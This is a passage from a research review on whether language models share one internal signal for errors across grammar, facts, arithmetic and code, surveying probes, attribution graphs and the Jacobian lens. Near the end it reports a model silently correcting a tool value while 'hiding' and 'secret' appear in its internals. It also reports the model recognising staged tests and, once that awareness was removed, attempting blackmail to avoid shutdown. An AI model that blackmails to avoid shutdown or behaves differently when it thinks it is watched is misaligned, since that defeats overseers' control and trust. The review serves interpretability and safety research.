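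The feature also fired on some sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, such as "I don't remember what all I said?" The team suspected the labels were wrong, so they had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and took a majority vote, which differed from the labels 25% of the time. On those sentences, a classifier using only feature 369585 matched the vote considerably more often than an ordinary linear probe or a probe using 128 features, though all three were trained on the original labels. This is probably because a probe with many weights can learn the mistakes in its labels, while a classifier with one feature can learn little more than a threshold.

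The judges were language models, however, so they and Gemma may treat the same sentences as odd. In an earlier study, native speakers disagreed with only 13% of CoLA's labels. The feature may partly track what language models treat as odd, which is not quite the same as what is ungrammatical.

An ungrammatical sentence can be more common than a grammatical one. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, give the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which is ungrammatical but a common mistake. A correct sentence about a key too rusted to fit its keyhole is probably much rarer. To separate grammaticality from rarity, they took 50,000 ordinary sentences, made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling tokens, and trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the copies.

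On datasets of real grammatical errors, this probe generally did better than the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences. It did worse than the probabilities on pairs where both sentences were grammatical but one was implausible, as a detector of bad grammar should. The probe was trained only on English, but in Gemma 2 9B it scored 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for the probabilities. About ten well-chosen neurons were enough for a working probe. Random sets of neurons also carried some of the signal, so the information is spread widely across neurons.

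Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested whether the signal generalizes across types of grammatical error in 25 models. For each model, they took the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, usually with a single type of error, and used it as a probe on other types. A probe counted as successful if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points.

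On average, 56% of Li and Kim's grammar probes succeeded on grammatical errors, but only 11% succeeded on sentences that differed in truth, plausibility or other qualities, such as how easy they are to picture. Close to 11% of the probes for those qualities succeeded on grammatical errors. When Li and Kim removed from each grammar direction the part it shared with those qualities, the grammar probes worked about as well as before.

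Two further tests support the view that the probes detect grammatical errors. The signal appeared on the error, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump", but not on the word before it. Li and Kim also trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn the wrong rule. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

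This is evidence for a general signal within grammar and against a single signal for grammar and truth. But only 11 of the 26 comparison datasets concern truth, so the 11% success rate does not measure transfer to truth alone. The probes are also fairly weak: even in the five models with the clearest signal, successful probes averaged only about 67% accuracy on English, where guessing gives 50%. And they read only the final layer, so they could miss a signal common to both kinds of flaw in earlier layers.

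### False statements

A false sentence can have perfect spelling and grammar, so a model needs knowledge to detect it. Researchers usually look for this knowledge with a truth direction, which they compute from labelled statements. They run each statement through the model and record the activation *x* at the final full stop, in one chosen layer. They average these activations over the true statements (μ_true), the false ones (μ_false) and all of them together (μ). The simplest version is then:

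θ = μ_true − μ_false

score = θ · (x − μ)

A positive score means "true" and a negative one means "false". If the true statements average (4, 1) and an equal number of false ones average (1, 1), the direction is (3, 0) and the overall average is (2.5, 1). A new statement with the activation (2, 3) scores 3 × (−0.5) + 0 × 2 = −1.5, so the probe classifies it as false. The second coordinate has no effect because its average is the same for both groups.

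*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds an axis separating true from false statements in fourteen models, using pairs of true and false statements without labels showing which is true. The method recovers the axis only up to its sign, so a person has to decide which end means "true". The model could be marking truth, falsehood or both, whereas an error feature should be active only on the flawed statement.

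Marks and Tegmark found in 2024 that truth directions carried over between topics and sentence structures, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026). *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also reports that truth probes generalise well, but Poulis and colleagues note that its results were strong for simple logical changes to a statement and weaker for harder sets of questions.

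In their own experiments, whether probes worked on negated statements depended on the layer. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they consistently labelled true statements false and false ones true.

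One explanation is that the early layers encode only whether the city and the country are associated. A detector built on those layers would correctly flag "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", but it would also flag the true sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome". Probes on the middle layers worked well on both affirmative and negated statements.

Probes did worse on harder statements, even when the facts were familiar. The researchers wrote claims about how many cities in a list are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. So the model's activations indicate whether the longer claims are true, but along a different direction from the one that works for the shorter claims.

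The truth direction also changed when Poulis and colleagues added the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles. The probes' performance, which dropped sharply in some layers with the question added, is better evidence than the angle of whether the two signals are related. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary angle between two truth directions explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a measure that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary explained 98%.

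In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, translating them or reordering the words to imitate Yoda's speech. They trained new probes on each altered set, so that no probe was tested on a kind of change missing from its training data. For simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the altered text became less probable. They found similar declines across four model families and four datasets, including on questions that the model had answered correctly.

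This doesn't show that typos and false claims trigger the same error signal. Suppose true statements score 2 and false ones −2, and a typo lowers every score by 1. The new scores, 1 and −3, are just as easy to separate, so the AUROC stays the same. The AUROC falls only if the scores of true and false statements overlap more, which would happen if typos made it harder for the model to recognise the facts. One could test for a shared signal by checking whether adding a typo to a true statement moves its score towards "false" on a probe trained on clean text.

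### Does any feature cover more than one kind of flaw?

None of these studies shows a dictionary feature that responds to more than one of the three kinds of flaw. Feature 369585 is the best candidate, but Kantamneni and colleagues report testing it only on grammatical acceptability. A simple next test would be to measure its activation on misspelt sentences, false sentences and the correct version of each.

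*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) combines several dictionary features into a single truth direction. It presents a claim, asks the model "Is this claim factually correct? Answer Yes or No", and reads the features just before the model answers. A classifier then learns a weight for each feature, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A single feature could still account for most of the classifier's accuracy.

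Another difficulty is that features read at this point may represent the coming answer rather than the falsehood. A model that judges correctly would also prepare to answer "No" if asked whether "Turn rihgt at the corner" is spelt correctly, or whether "The keys is on the table" is grammatical. A feature for that answer would respond to all three kinds of flaw and could easily be mistaken for a general error feature. Asking "Does this sentence contain a mistake?" would help to distinguish the two, because the right answer for a flawed sentence would then be "Yes".

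## Whether error signals carry over from one kind of task to another

If the one-concept hypothesis is right, an error detector built on arithmetic should also work on logic or trivia. Researchers have tested this with probes and, less often, with classifiers that take attribution graphs as input.

### Faulty steps in attribution graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) introduced Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They treat an attribution graph as something like a log of a program's operations and look in it for signs that an operation went wrong.

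The team trained a transcoder for the MLP in each layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and replaced the MLPs with the transcoders. The altered model then solved problems step by step, and the team built an attribution graph for each step. They cut each graph down to the parts responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output and took a fixed set of measurements from it. These include the number of active features, their strength and influence, which layers they come from, how densely they are connected, and how certain the model is of its next token. A classifier made of many small decision trees used these measurements to predict whether the step was wrong.

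The team used three kinds of problem: Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false"), arithmetic expressions, and school maths questions from GSM8K. A program checked the steps in the first two. For GSM8K, a larger model judged each step, and the team reviewed many of its judgments by hand.

The table gives the AUROC for each combination. The last column is the best score the team got from the model's output alone, without training a classifier.

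| Tested on | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Output only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.616 | 0.458 | 0.652 | 0.588 |
| Arithmetic | 0.696 | 0.925 | 0.551 | 0.905 | 0.765 |
| GSM8K | 0.444 | 0.570 | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.626 |

CRV works well on arithmetic and moderately well on the other two tasks. It is less useful on the Boolean task than its score suggests, because only 0.2% of the steps are wrong. To catch 19 of the 20 errors expected in 10,000 steps, its classifier would also have to flag about 7,900 correct ones.

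Most of the signal disappears when the task changes. The arithmetic classifier scores 0.570 on GSM8K, even though GSM8K also requires arithmetic. The GSM8K classifier falls below 0.5 on Boolean problems, so it tends to give correct steps higher error scores than wrong ones. Transfer between arithmetic and Boolean expressions is better, but the Boolean classifier still does worse on arithmetic than the simple output score. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns.

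That conclusion holds for these measurements, but they are poorly suited to finding a shared error feature. Like the graph statistics in *CodeCircuit*, they don't record which features are active. The classifier also depends on fixed thresholds. Suppose a correct step typically has 300 active features in arithmetic and 500 in GSM8K, and an error lowers the number by 50 in both. A rule that flags steps with fewer than 275 features would work in arithmetic but never flag anything in GSM8K. Subtracting each task's average from the measurements would remove this problem.

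The classifier trained on all three tasks nearly matches the single-task classifiers on arithmetic and GSM8K, but not on Boolean problems. This doesn't show that the tasks share an error signal, because decision trees can identify which task a step comes from and then apply a separate rule for that task.

CRV's classifier may work partly by recognising steps that are clearly sound, and it may not be detecting a mark of error at all. When the team plotted CRV's measurements in two dimensions, the wrong steps fell inside the region of the correct ones, while some correct steps lay in a region of their own.

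### Silencing a multiplication feature

Zhao and colleagues also used CRV to repair a mistake. The model had to evaluate `(7*((5+9)+7))`. It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105 instead of 147. CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the measurements that most influenced the classifier's output pointed to an unusually active feature in a late layer. They traced this to feature 91814 in the last layer, which is strongly associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero at that step, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer.

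The feature concerns multiplication, not error. It is presumably just as active when multiplying is correct, and suppressing it then would probably cause a mistake. In another case, the team corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. Both repairs depended on people working out what the feature meant and whether to strengthen or suppress it.

The feature is in the last layer, which also limits what we can conclude from the repair. No later layer could use the change to rework the calculation. The faulty step began with "Multiply" and the repaired one with "Add", so the team may only have made "Multiply" less likely, after which the model continued correctly from "Add".

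### Probes for wrong answers

Researchers have tested transfer on more tasks with probes, which require far fewer resources than attribution graphs. Most of these probes are used to look for signals of the model's own errors, before or after it answers a question.

Early results conflicted. According to the literature survey in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), Azaria and Mitchell found in 2023 that probes trained on true and false statements about several subjects also worked on another subject. Orgad and colleagues later trained probes on a wide range of question-answering datasets and found that a probe trained on one generally failed on the others.

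Azizian and colleagues tested transfer across seven datasets, mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred well among three datasets of general factual questions, but poorly to or from biology questions and maths problems. Probes that transferred well to each other's datasets tended to point in similar directions. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The team describes these pairs as nearly orthogonal, but this overstates the result, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

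*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller cosines. It compares the average activations for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Across five models, the cosines between the directions for school science, biology and popular misconceptions were at most 0.31, and most were below 0.17. In three of the models, using the science direction to choose answers to world history questions beat choosing the most probable answer by 7 to 22 percentage points. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible ending for a passage, it did 11 to 27 points worse. But directions trained on HellaSwag itself also did worse than choosing the most probable answer in two of the three models. There may have been little signal to find, so the HellaSwag result is weak evidence about transfer.

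Transfer from facts to mathematics depends on the kind of mathematics. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes read the end of the question, before the model began its answer. They scored 0.78 to 0.86 on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K. Training on more trivia questions didn't help, although probes trained on GSM8K itself worked reasonably well.

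The subject alone can't explain this difference, because both tests are arithmetic. The model can answer a short sum at once, as it can a trivia question, while a GSM8K problem takes several steps. When the model finishes reading a trivia question, it may already have retrieved an answer or failed to, but with a long word problem it may not make its mistake until several steps into the solution.

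Probes have transferred better between mathematics and logic. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues split the written reasoning of several models into sections that each end with a possible answer, and trained probes to predict whether that answer was right. The table shows their results for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. MATH and AIME are sets of competition problems, and KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

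| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Transfer between MATH and KnowLogic, a logic dataset, is about equally good in both directions when measured against a probe trained on the target dataset. On KnowLogic, the MATH probe keeps about three quarters of the KnowLogic probe's advantage over guessing (0.13 out of 0.17), and on MATH, the KnowLogic probe keeps about 70% of the MATH probe's advantage (0.24 out of 0.34). Transfer from logic to maths looks much better in the raw scores, but even the probe trained on KnowLogic scores only 0.67 on that dataset, so no transferred probe could be expected to score much higher. The GSM8K probe does transfer badly to logic.

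AUROC also doesn't measure whether a probe's predicted probabilities are accurate. The KnowLogic probe ranked the AIME answers as well as a probe trained on AIME, but its predicted probabilities were off by 31 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for the AIME probe. A developer who chose an alarm threshold on logic puzzles would have to choose a new one for competition maths.

Studies of hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were fact, also disagree about transfer. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) compares six domains and reports that detectors average an AUROC of 0.783 on their own domain and 0.563 on another. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) finds that detectors perform almost at random even when moved between similar question-answering datasets.

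Some error signals do carry over between tasks. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a detector that measures how a model's activations change when the input is disturbed. After training only on trivia questions, it averaged about 0.73 on a reading-comprehension test. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. In both cases, the tasks mostly depend on knowing or finding facts, which fits the pattern Azizian and colleagues found.

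### A shared signal that transfers badly

Failed transfer shows that a detector is unsafe to use on the new task without further checks, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model has a shared error signal.

Suppose an error in any domain shifts the activation in two ways at once. One part of the shift has length 1 and is the same in every domain. The other part has length 2 and is different in each domain, at right angles to everything else. The shifts for two domains could then be:

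code error = (1, 2, 0)

arithmetic error = (1, 0, 2)

The two shifts are (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), where the first coordinate is the shared part. Their dot product is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 1, and each has length √(1² + 2²) = √5, so their cosine is 1 / (√5 × √5) = 0.2. By the usual standards of this literature, the two directions would count as nearly orthogonal, even though every error in both domains produces the shared signal.

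Suppose that activations also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A detector that points along the code shift separates faulty code from correct code by √5, or 2.24 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. On arithmetic, it separates faulty from correct cases by only 1/√5, or 0.45 standard deviations, and its AUROC drops to 0.62. The detector still picks up the shared signal, but four fifths of its squared length lies along a coordinate unrelated to arithmetic errors.

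The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit on a shared signal. If the shared part has length *a* and each domain's own part has length *b*, then

cosine = a² / (a² + b²)

A cosine of 0.17 would mean that each domain's own part is about 2.2 times as long as the shared part. So Armstrong and colleagues' results are evidence against one signal accounting for most of the difference between right and wrong answers, but they are compatible with a smaller shared part. They also estimated each direction from only 50 questions, and random errors in the estimates would make the measured cosines smaller.

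A small positive cosine doesn't prove that two directions share a part, because the cosine expected by chance depends on how many dimensions the activations effectively fill. The residual stream in one of these models has 1,536 dimensions. If activations varied equally in all of them, two random directions would typically have a cosine about 0.03 above or below zero, and 0.17 would be far from chance. But activations vary more in some dimensions than in others. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively fill fewer than 100 dimensions of an 8,192-dimensional space. In 100 dimensions, the typical cosine is about 0.1 above or below zero, so 0.17 would be unremarkable.

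Transfer can also fail for reasons unrelated to errors. Armstrong and colleagues tried their science direction on trivia answers that the model had written freely, and it did not help pick the best of five. They attribute this to the format, since the direction came from short answers such as "Photosynthesis" and the trivia answers were full sentences. The choice of layer also matters, as it did for the truth probes that Poulis and colleagues tested on negated statements.

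### Training on several tasks and testing on another

Training on several domains might reveal the shared part even if training on one can't. Suppose a detector's direction is the average of the error shifts in *n* domains. The shared part is the same in every domain, so its length stays 1 after averaging. The domain-specific parts point in different directions, so they partly cancel, and their average has length 2/√n. As training domains are added, the detector's direction therefore gets closer to the shared one. The researcher then tests the detector on a domain left out of training.

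| Detector | AUROC on the left-out domain |
|---|---|
| Trained on 1 other domain | 0.62 |
| Trained on 3 other domains | 0.68 |
| Trained on 6 other domains | 0.71 |
| Exactly the shared direction | 0.76 |
| Trained on the left-out domain itself | 0.94 |

These numbers come from the same example. If the domains shared no part of the error signal, the first three rows would all be 0.50, no matter how many domains the researcher trained on. A score above 0.50 that rises as the researcher adds training domains is therefore a sign of a shared signal. It can still be well below a specialist's score, because even a perfect copy of the shared direction lacks the part of the signal specific to that domain.

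A test of transfer must exclude the test domain from the detector's training data. If errors in three domains shift the activation by (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), they have no shared component, yet a detector pointing along (1, 1, 1) would score 0.79 in all three because it combines three separate detectors. The same objection applies to the probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their kinds of truth together. They suggest that such a general direction may be a combination of specific ones, which would explain why steering along it did not make the model more accurate.

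Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of their seven datasets and tested them on the one left out. On every dataset, these probes did substantially worse than specialist probes trained on that dataset. More complex detectors didn't help. The team also used answers from the left-out dataset to look for the best possible combination of the other six directions, but this fell short of the specialist too.

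They conclude that models have several incompatible "geometries of truth". But the example predicts a gap between these probes and the specialists even when a shared signal exists, with the probes scoring 0.71 and the specialists 0.94. The best combination of the six other directions would also score 0.71, since it can't include the part specific to the seventh domain. The relevant tests of the one-concept hypothesis are whether the probes beat guessing on the left-out dataset and whether they improve as the training set becomes more varied.

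Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report such an improvement. They first trained probes only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and tested them on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. They then trained on three datasets at a time and tested on one they had left out. The table shows the average AUROC on the three test sets.

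| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

This is good evidence that poor transfer from one dataset can hide a signal that several datasets share. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues (2024) also suggests this. According to Ying and colleagues, probes in that study lost about 25% accuracy on new datasets when trained on only one, while training on more than 40 gave robust results.

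Cho and colleagues changed the kind of training data as well as the number of datasets. They trained all the single-dataset probes on TruthfulQA, which is unusual because many people believe its wrong answers. Adding ordinary science questions may have helped mainly because they resemble the ordinary questions in the test sets. A fairer comparison would use the best single dataset for each test. The averages also exclude HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated answers, on which the TruthfulQA probes scored only 0.18 to 0.47. A new probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA probe's. All five datasets consist of English questions or claims, with no mathematics or code.

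Code is the largest gap in these experiments. *CHORD* (2026) describes detectors trained on a mixture that includes trivia, GSM8K and the MBPP programming exercises. The detectors work well as long as the model stays the same, but their training data includes every kind of task, so a detector could have learned a separate rule for each.

A better test would train the detector on facts, arithmetic, logic and flawed prose, but not code. Each domain would need equal numbers of faulty and sound examples, and the researcher would subtract the domain's average activation so that the detector couldn't use the topic. The researcher would also need to remove simple clues that domains share, such as length, since long problems tend to be harder in both maths and programming. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* does this by predicting each number in the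 activation from the length of the prompt and subtracting the prediction, and its probe for code still worked afterwards. If a detector trained on the other domains also worked on code after this correction, that would rule out length as an explanation, but not difficulty.

### Does the detector follow the truth or the model's opinion?

Two probes can both predict wrong answers while using different information. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's activations for the same question. For factual questions, the model's own activations better predict whether its answer will be right, presumably because models have learned different facts. For mathematics, a model's own activations have no consistent advantage, and on one dataset the other models' activations usually do better. So a maths probe may mostly measure how hard the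 problem is, which any capable model can estimate from the question. If a factual probe instead measures which facts the model has learned, its failure on GSM8K isn't surprising.

Successful transfer can be just as hard to interpret. A model usually believes its right answers and doubts at least some of its wrong ones, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers may really be reading the model's opinion. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors, eight times each. From each question with both right and wrong answers, Lu took one of each and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. Only pairs with two clear verdicts stayed in the study. The answers then fall into four groups:

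| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

An ordinary probe for correctness can do well by separating A from D, where truth and opinion agree. Lu used the average activation μ of each group to calculate a separate direction for each:

opinion = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

correctness = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

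The first averages two comparisons between answers that are both right or both wrong and differ only in the verdict. The second averages two comparisons between answers that have the same verdict but differ in correctness. The activations come from the end of the answer, before Lu asked for a verdict.

Lu then tested each direction on the other subject, using only groups B and C, where the model rejects every right answer and accepts every wrong one. The opinion direction transferred in all four models, from maths to films and from films to maths, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction scored between 0.17 and 0.44. In these groups, a score below 0.5 means that even the correctness direction tended to track the model's opinion. An ordinary probe trained only on right and wrong answers did the same in all eight tests. The pattern also held on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which Lu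 had not used to calculate the directions.

Even within a single subject, the correctness direction predicted correctness in groups B and C in only one of eight cases, so the failure isn't mainly one of transfer. The test is also severe, because it uses only answers the model is confidently wrong about, where the information inside the model is likely to be misleading. It doesn't show how often ordinary probes are wrong on ordinary answers.

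A detector that follows the model's opinion will miss errors that the model doesn't detect, which limits its use to developers who want to catch mistakes. The result is more encouraging for the one-concept hypothesis. A model can only mark the errors it detects, so a shared internal signal should follow the model's own judgement. Lu's opinion direction is a plausible candidate for this signal because it carries over between two very different tasks, calculating a number and remembering an actor's name.

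However, the direction is only a candidate error signal. Lu points out that it may reflect the model's commitment to an answer instead of a check on whether the answer is right, and familiar or fluent answers might produce the same effect. The study also covers only answers that the model gave or that Lu presented as the model's own, so it is unknown whether the direction responds to a bug or a false sentence in someone else's text. Lu also did not steer the models along the direction, which would be needed to find out whether the signal affects what they write.

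## Reading a model's unspoken judgement of error as words

A probe is trained to detect only what its labels mark, so it is hard to tell whether a probe for buggy code and a probe for false sums detect the same thing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which needs no labels and turns any activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. Code, sums and prose all share this vocabulary, so researchers can check whether words such as "error" and "wrong" appear in the lists for all three.

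### How the Jacobian lens works

A transformer chooses its next token by multiplying the last layer's residual stream by a fixed matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the same matrix to an earlier layer. This often produces nonsense, because earlier layers tend to represent concepts along different directions from the last one. The Jacobian lens first translates the activation with a second matrix, J:

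J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's residual stream at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small increase in each number of the earlier vector would change each number of the final vector. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these derivatives over token positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text to get one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by its layer's matrix, rescale the result as the model does before its output (norm), and score every token in the vocabulary with W_U. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

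Because the average includes later tokens, the lens can detect words that the model might output later, as well as its next word. Averaging over many passages removes effects that depend on a single passage. The top-ranked words are therefore those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to output, whether or not it outputs them this time.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "error" and "the". W_U takes the score for "error" from the first coordinate and the score for "the" from the second, but the later layers swap the two coordinates. For the activation (1, 3), the logit lens gives "error" a score of 1 and "the" a score of 3. The Jacobian lens first turns the activation into (3, 1). If we ignore the rescaling, "error" then has a softmax probability of 88%.

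*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, shows how the Jacobian lens and the logit lens differ on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", which contains neither "spider" nor "spiders". The Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appears in the logit lens only after layer 26.

### Which words appear when something is wrong

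Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other Claude models. The table lists the cases closest to error detection. One word in it comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which summarises the same research.

| What is wrong | Words near the top of the list | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Code has a bug that nobody has pointed out | ERROR | None reported |
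| Search results are fabricated | fake, injection, false, prompt, fraud, poison | None reported |
| The model's answer starts with a false fact | false, despite, although | An answer the model agrees with |
| The model's answer starts with an option it had rejected | BUT, false, despite, although | The option it prefers |
| A tool returns an incorrect value | secret | None reported |
| The model fails to suppress a thought | damn, words starting with "fail" | An instruction to think the thought |
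| A user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING | For 1,000 mg: safely, safe, maximum |

The code case is a single example with no reading for the repaired code, so it is unclear how often "ERROR" appears for working programs. Applying the lens to a 500-token file at 25 layers produces 12,500 lists, and a few of them could contain an error word by chance.

A variant called the oracle lens gives more detail by using a trained model to propose short phrases whose directions together rebuild part of the activation. On a function with a bug, just before the `return` line, it produced "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed". The first phrase describes the flaw and the second an error message, so this activation may carry both, which were hard to separate in Claude 3 Sonnet's code error feature. The model's continuations from that point contained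 only ordinary code, so the error message was not a prediction of the next few tokens. Either the model or the oracle also got the exception type wrong, since Python raises a `RuntimeError` when a program changes a dictionary's size while looping over it.

The experiment that produced "BUT" provides the best-controlled evidence on false claims. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obvious right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its answer for it with the option it had rejected, and read the lens straight after "Option A" or "Option B". "BUT" was much stronger here than when they started the answer with its preferred option, a false fact such as a wrong capital city, or an implausible choice by someone else. It was also much stronger than in the base model, which is Sonnet 4.5 before it was trained as an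 assistant.

In 88% of cases with "BUT", the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and it almost never backtracked, so "BUT" doesn't seem to predict a retraction. The words "false", "despite" and "although" are harder to interpret. After a false fact or an implausible choice, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped writing, so these words could be preparation for the correction. But they also appeared after rejected preferences, which are not false, so they may mark any conflict with what the model would have said. That would fit Lu's finding that correctness probes tend to follow the model's own opinion.

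The word "fake" has a similar problem. The fabricated search results claimed that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and Claude Opus 4.5 ignored them in its answer. The lens output suggests that the model distrusted the source, but "fake" might also appear when the model reads a true sentence on a forged page.

For arithmetic, Gurnee and colleagues do not report a reading for a false sum such as "5 + 8 = 16". The nearest case is the incorrect tool result, which Claude Opus 4.6 replaced with the right value without saying so. The word "secret" appeared in the readings right after the wrong value, but "hiding" had appeared before the tool returned anything. The instructions described tool calls as private, so both words may reflect secrecy rather than the error.

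The lens can show the steps of correct arithmetic. When Claude Opus 4.5 processed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. A simple next experiment would be to give the model "5 + 8 = 16" and check whether "13" appears, and whether a word like "wrong" follows it.

Misspellings appear only in a comparison between lenses, where one of six test sets involves typos. On that set, the Jacobian lens was much better than the logit lens at recovering a hidden word. That word is presumably the intended spelling. If so, the result shows that the model corrects typos, but not that it marks them as errors.

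The "damn" experiment concerns a lapse in the model's own processing. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to copy a sentence without thinking about a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden concept still appeared in the lens. Across 40 concepts, words starting with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.

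This looks like a model registering its own failure, but suppression failed in nearly every trial, so there were almost no successes for comparison. The instruction alone might produce both words, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the failure causes the words. In an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) count detecting one's own errors as part of self-monitoring. They see only "preliminary signatures" of self-monitoring in these models, and their examples concern honesty and recognizing tests.

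The lists give little evidence of a single concept of error. Only "false" and the milder "despite" and "although" are reported for more than one kind of problem in a text, and none of these is reported for code. The lists don't rule out a shared signal either, because the team picked out striking words after reading the lists. A fairer test would choose the error words in advance and score them on matched pairs of flawed and sound code, sums and sentences. Gurnee and colleagues did something like this for words about deception, such as "trick" and "secretly", in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks.

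### Do the error words affect what the model does?

Gurnee and colleagues report no experiment that removes or swaps "ERROR", "BUT" or "damn", so it is unknown whether the model uses any of them. They do have evidence that it uses other words. Each word has its own direction in a given layer, and they can swap the amounts of two directions in an activation without changing the rest of it. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer for the number of legs on a web-spinning animal from 8 to 6.

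Another experiment tested whether different tasks use the same direction. Swapping the "France" direction for the "China" direction changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, and 101 did so at double strength. The same design could test the one-concept hypothesis. An experimenter could swap "wrong" for "correct" while the model reads a bug, a false sum and a false sentence, then ask it to repair each one. Asking for a repair is better than asking for a verdict because the swap could directly change a one-word verdict.

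The closest existing experiment removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "fals" and other words that suggest a staged situation from Sonnet 4.5 during a test in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. These directions therefore affect behaviour, but here they indicated a staged test rather than a mistake.

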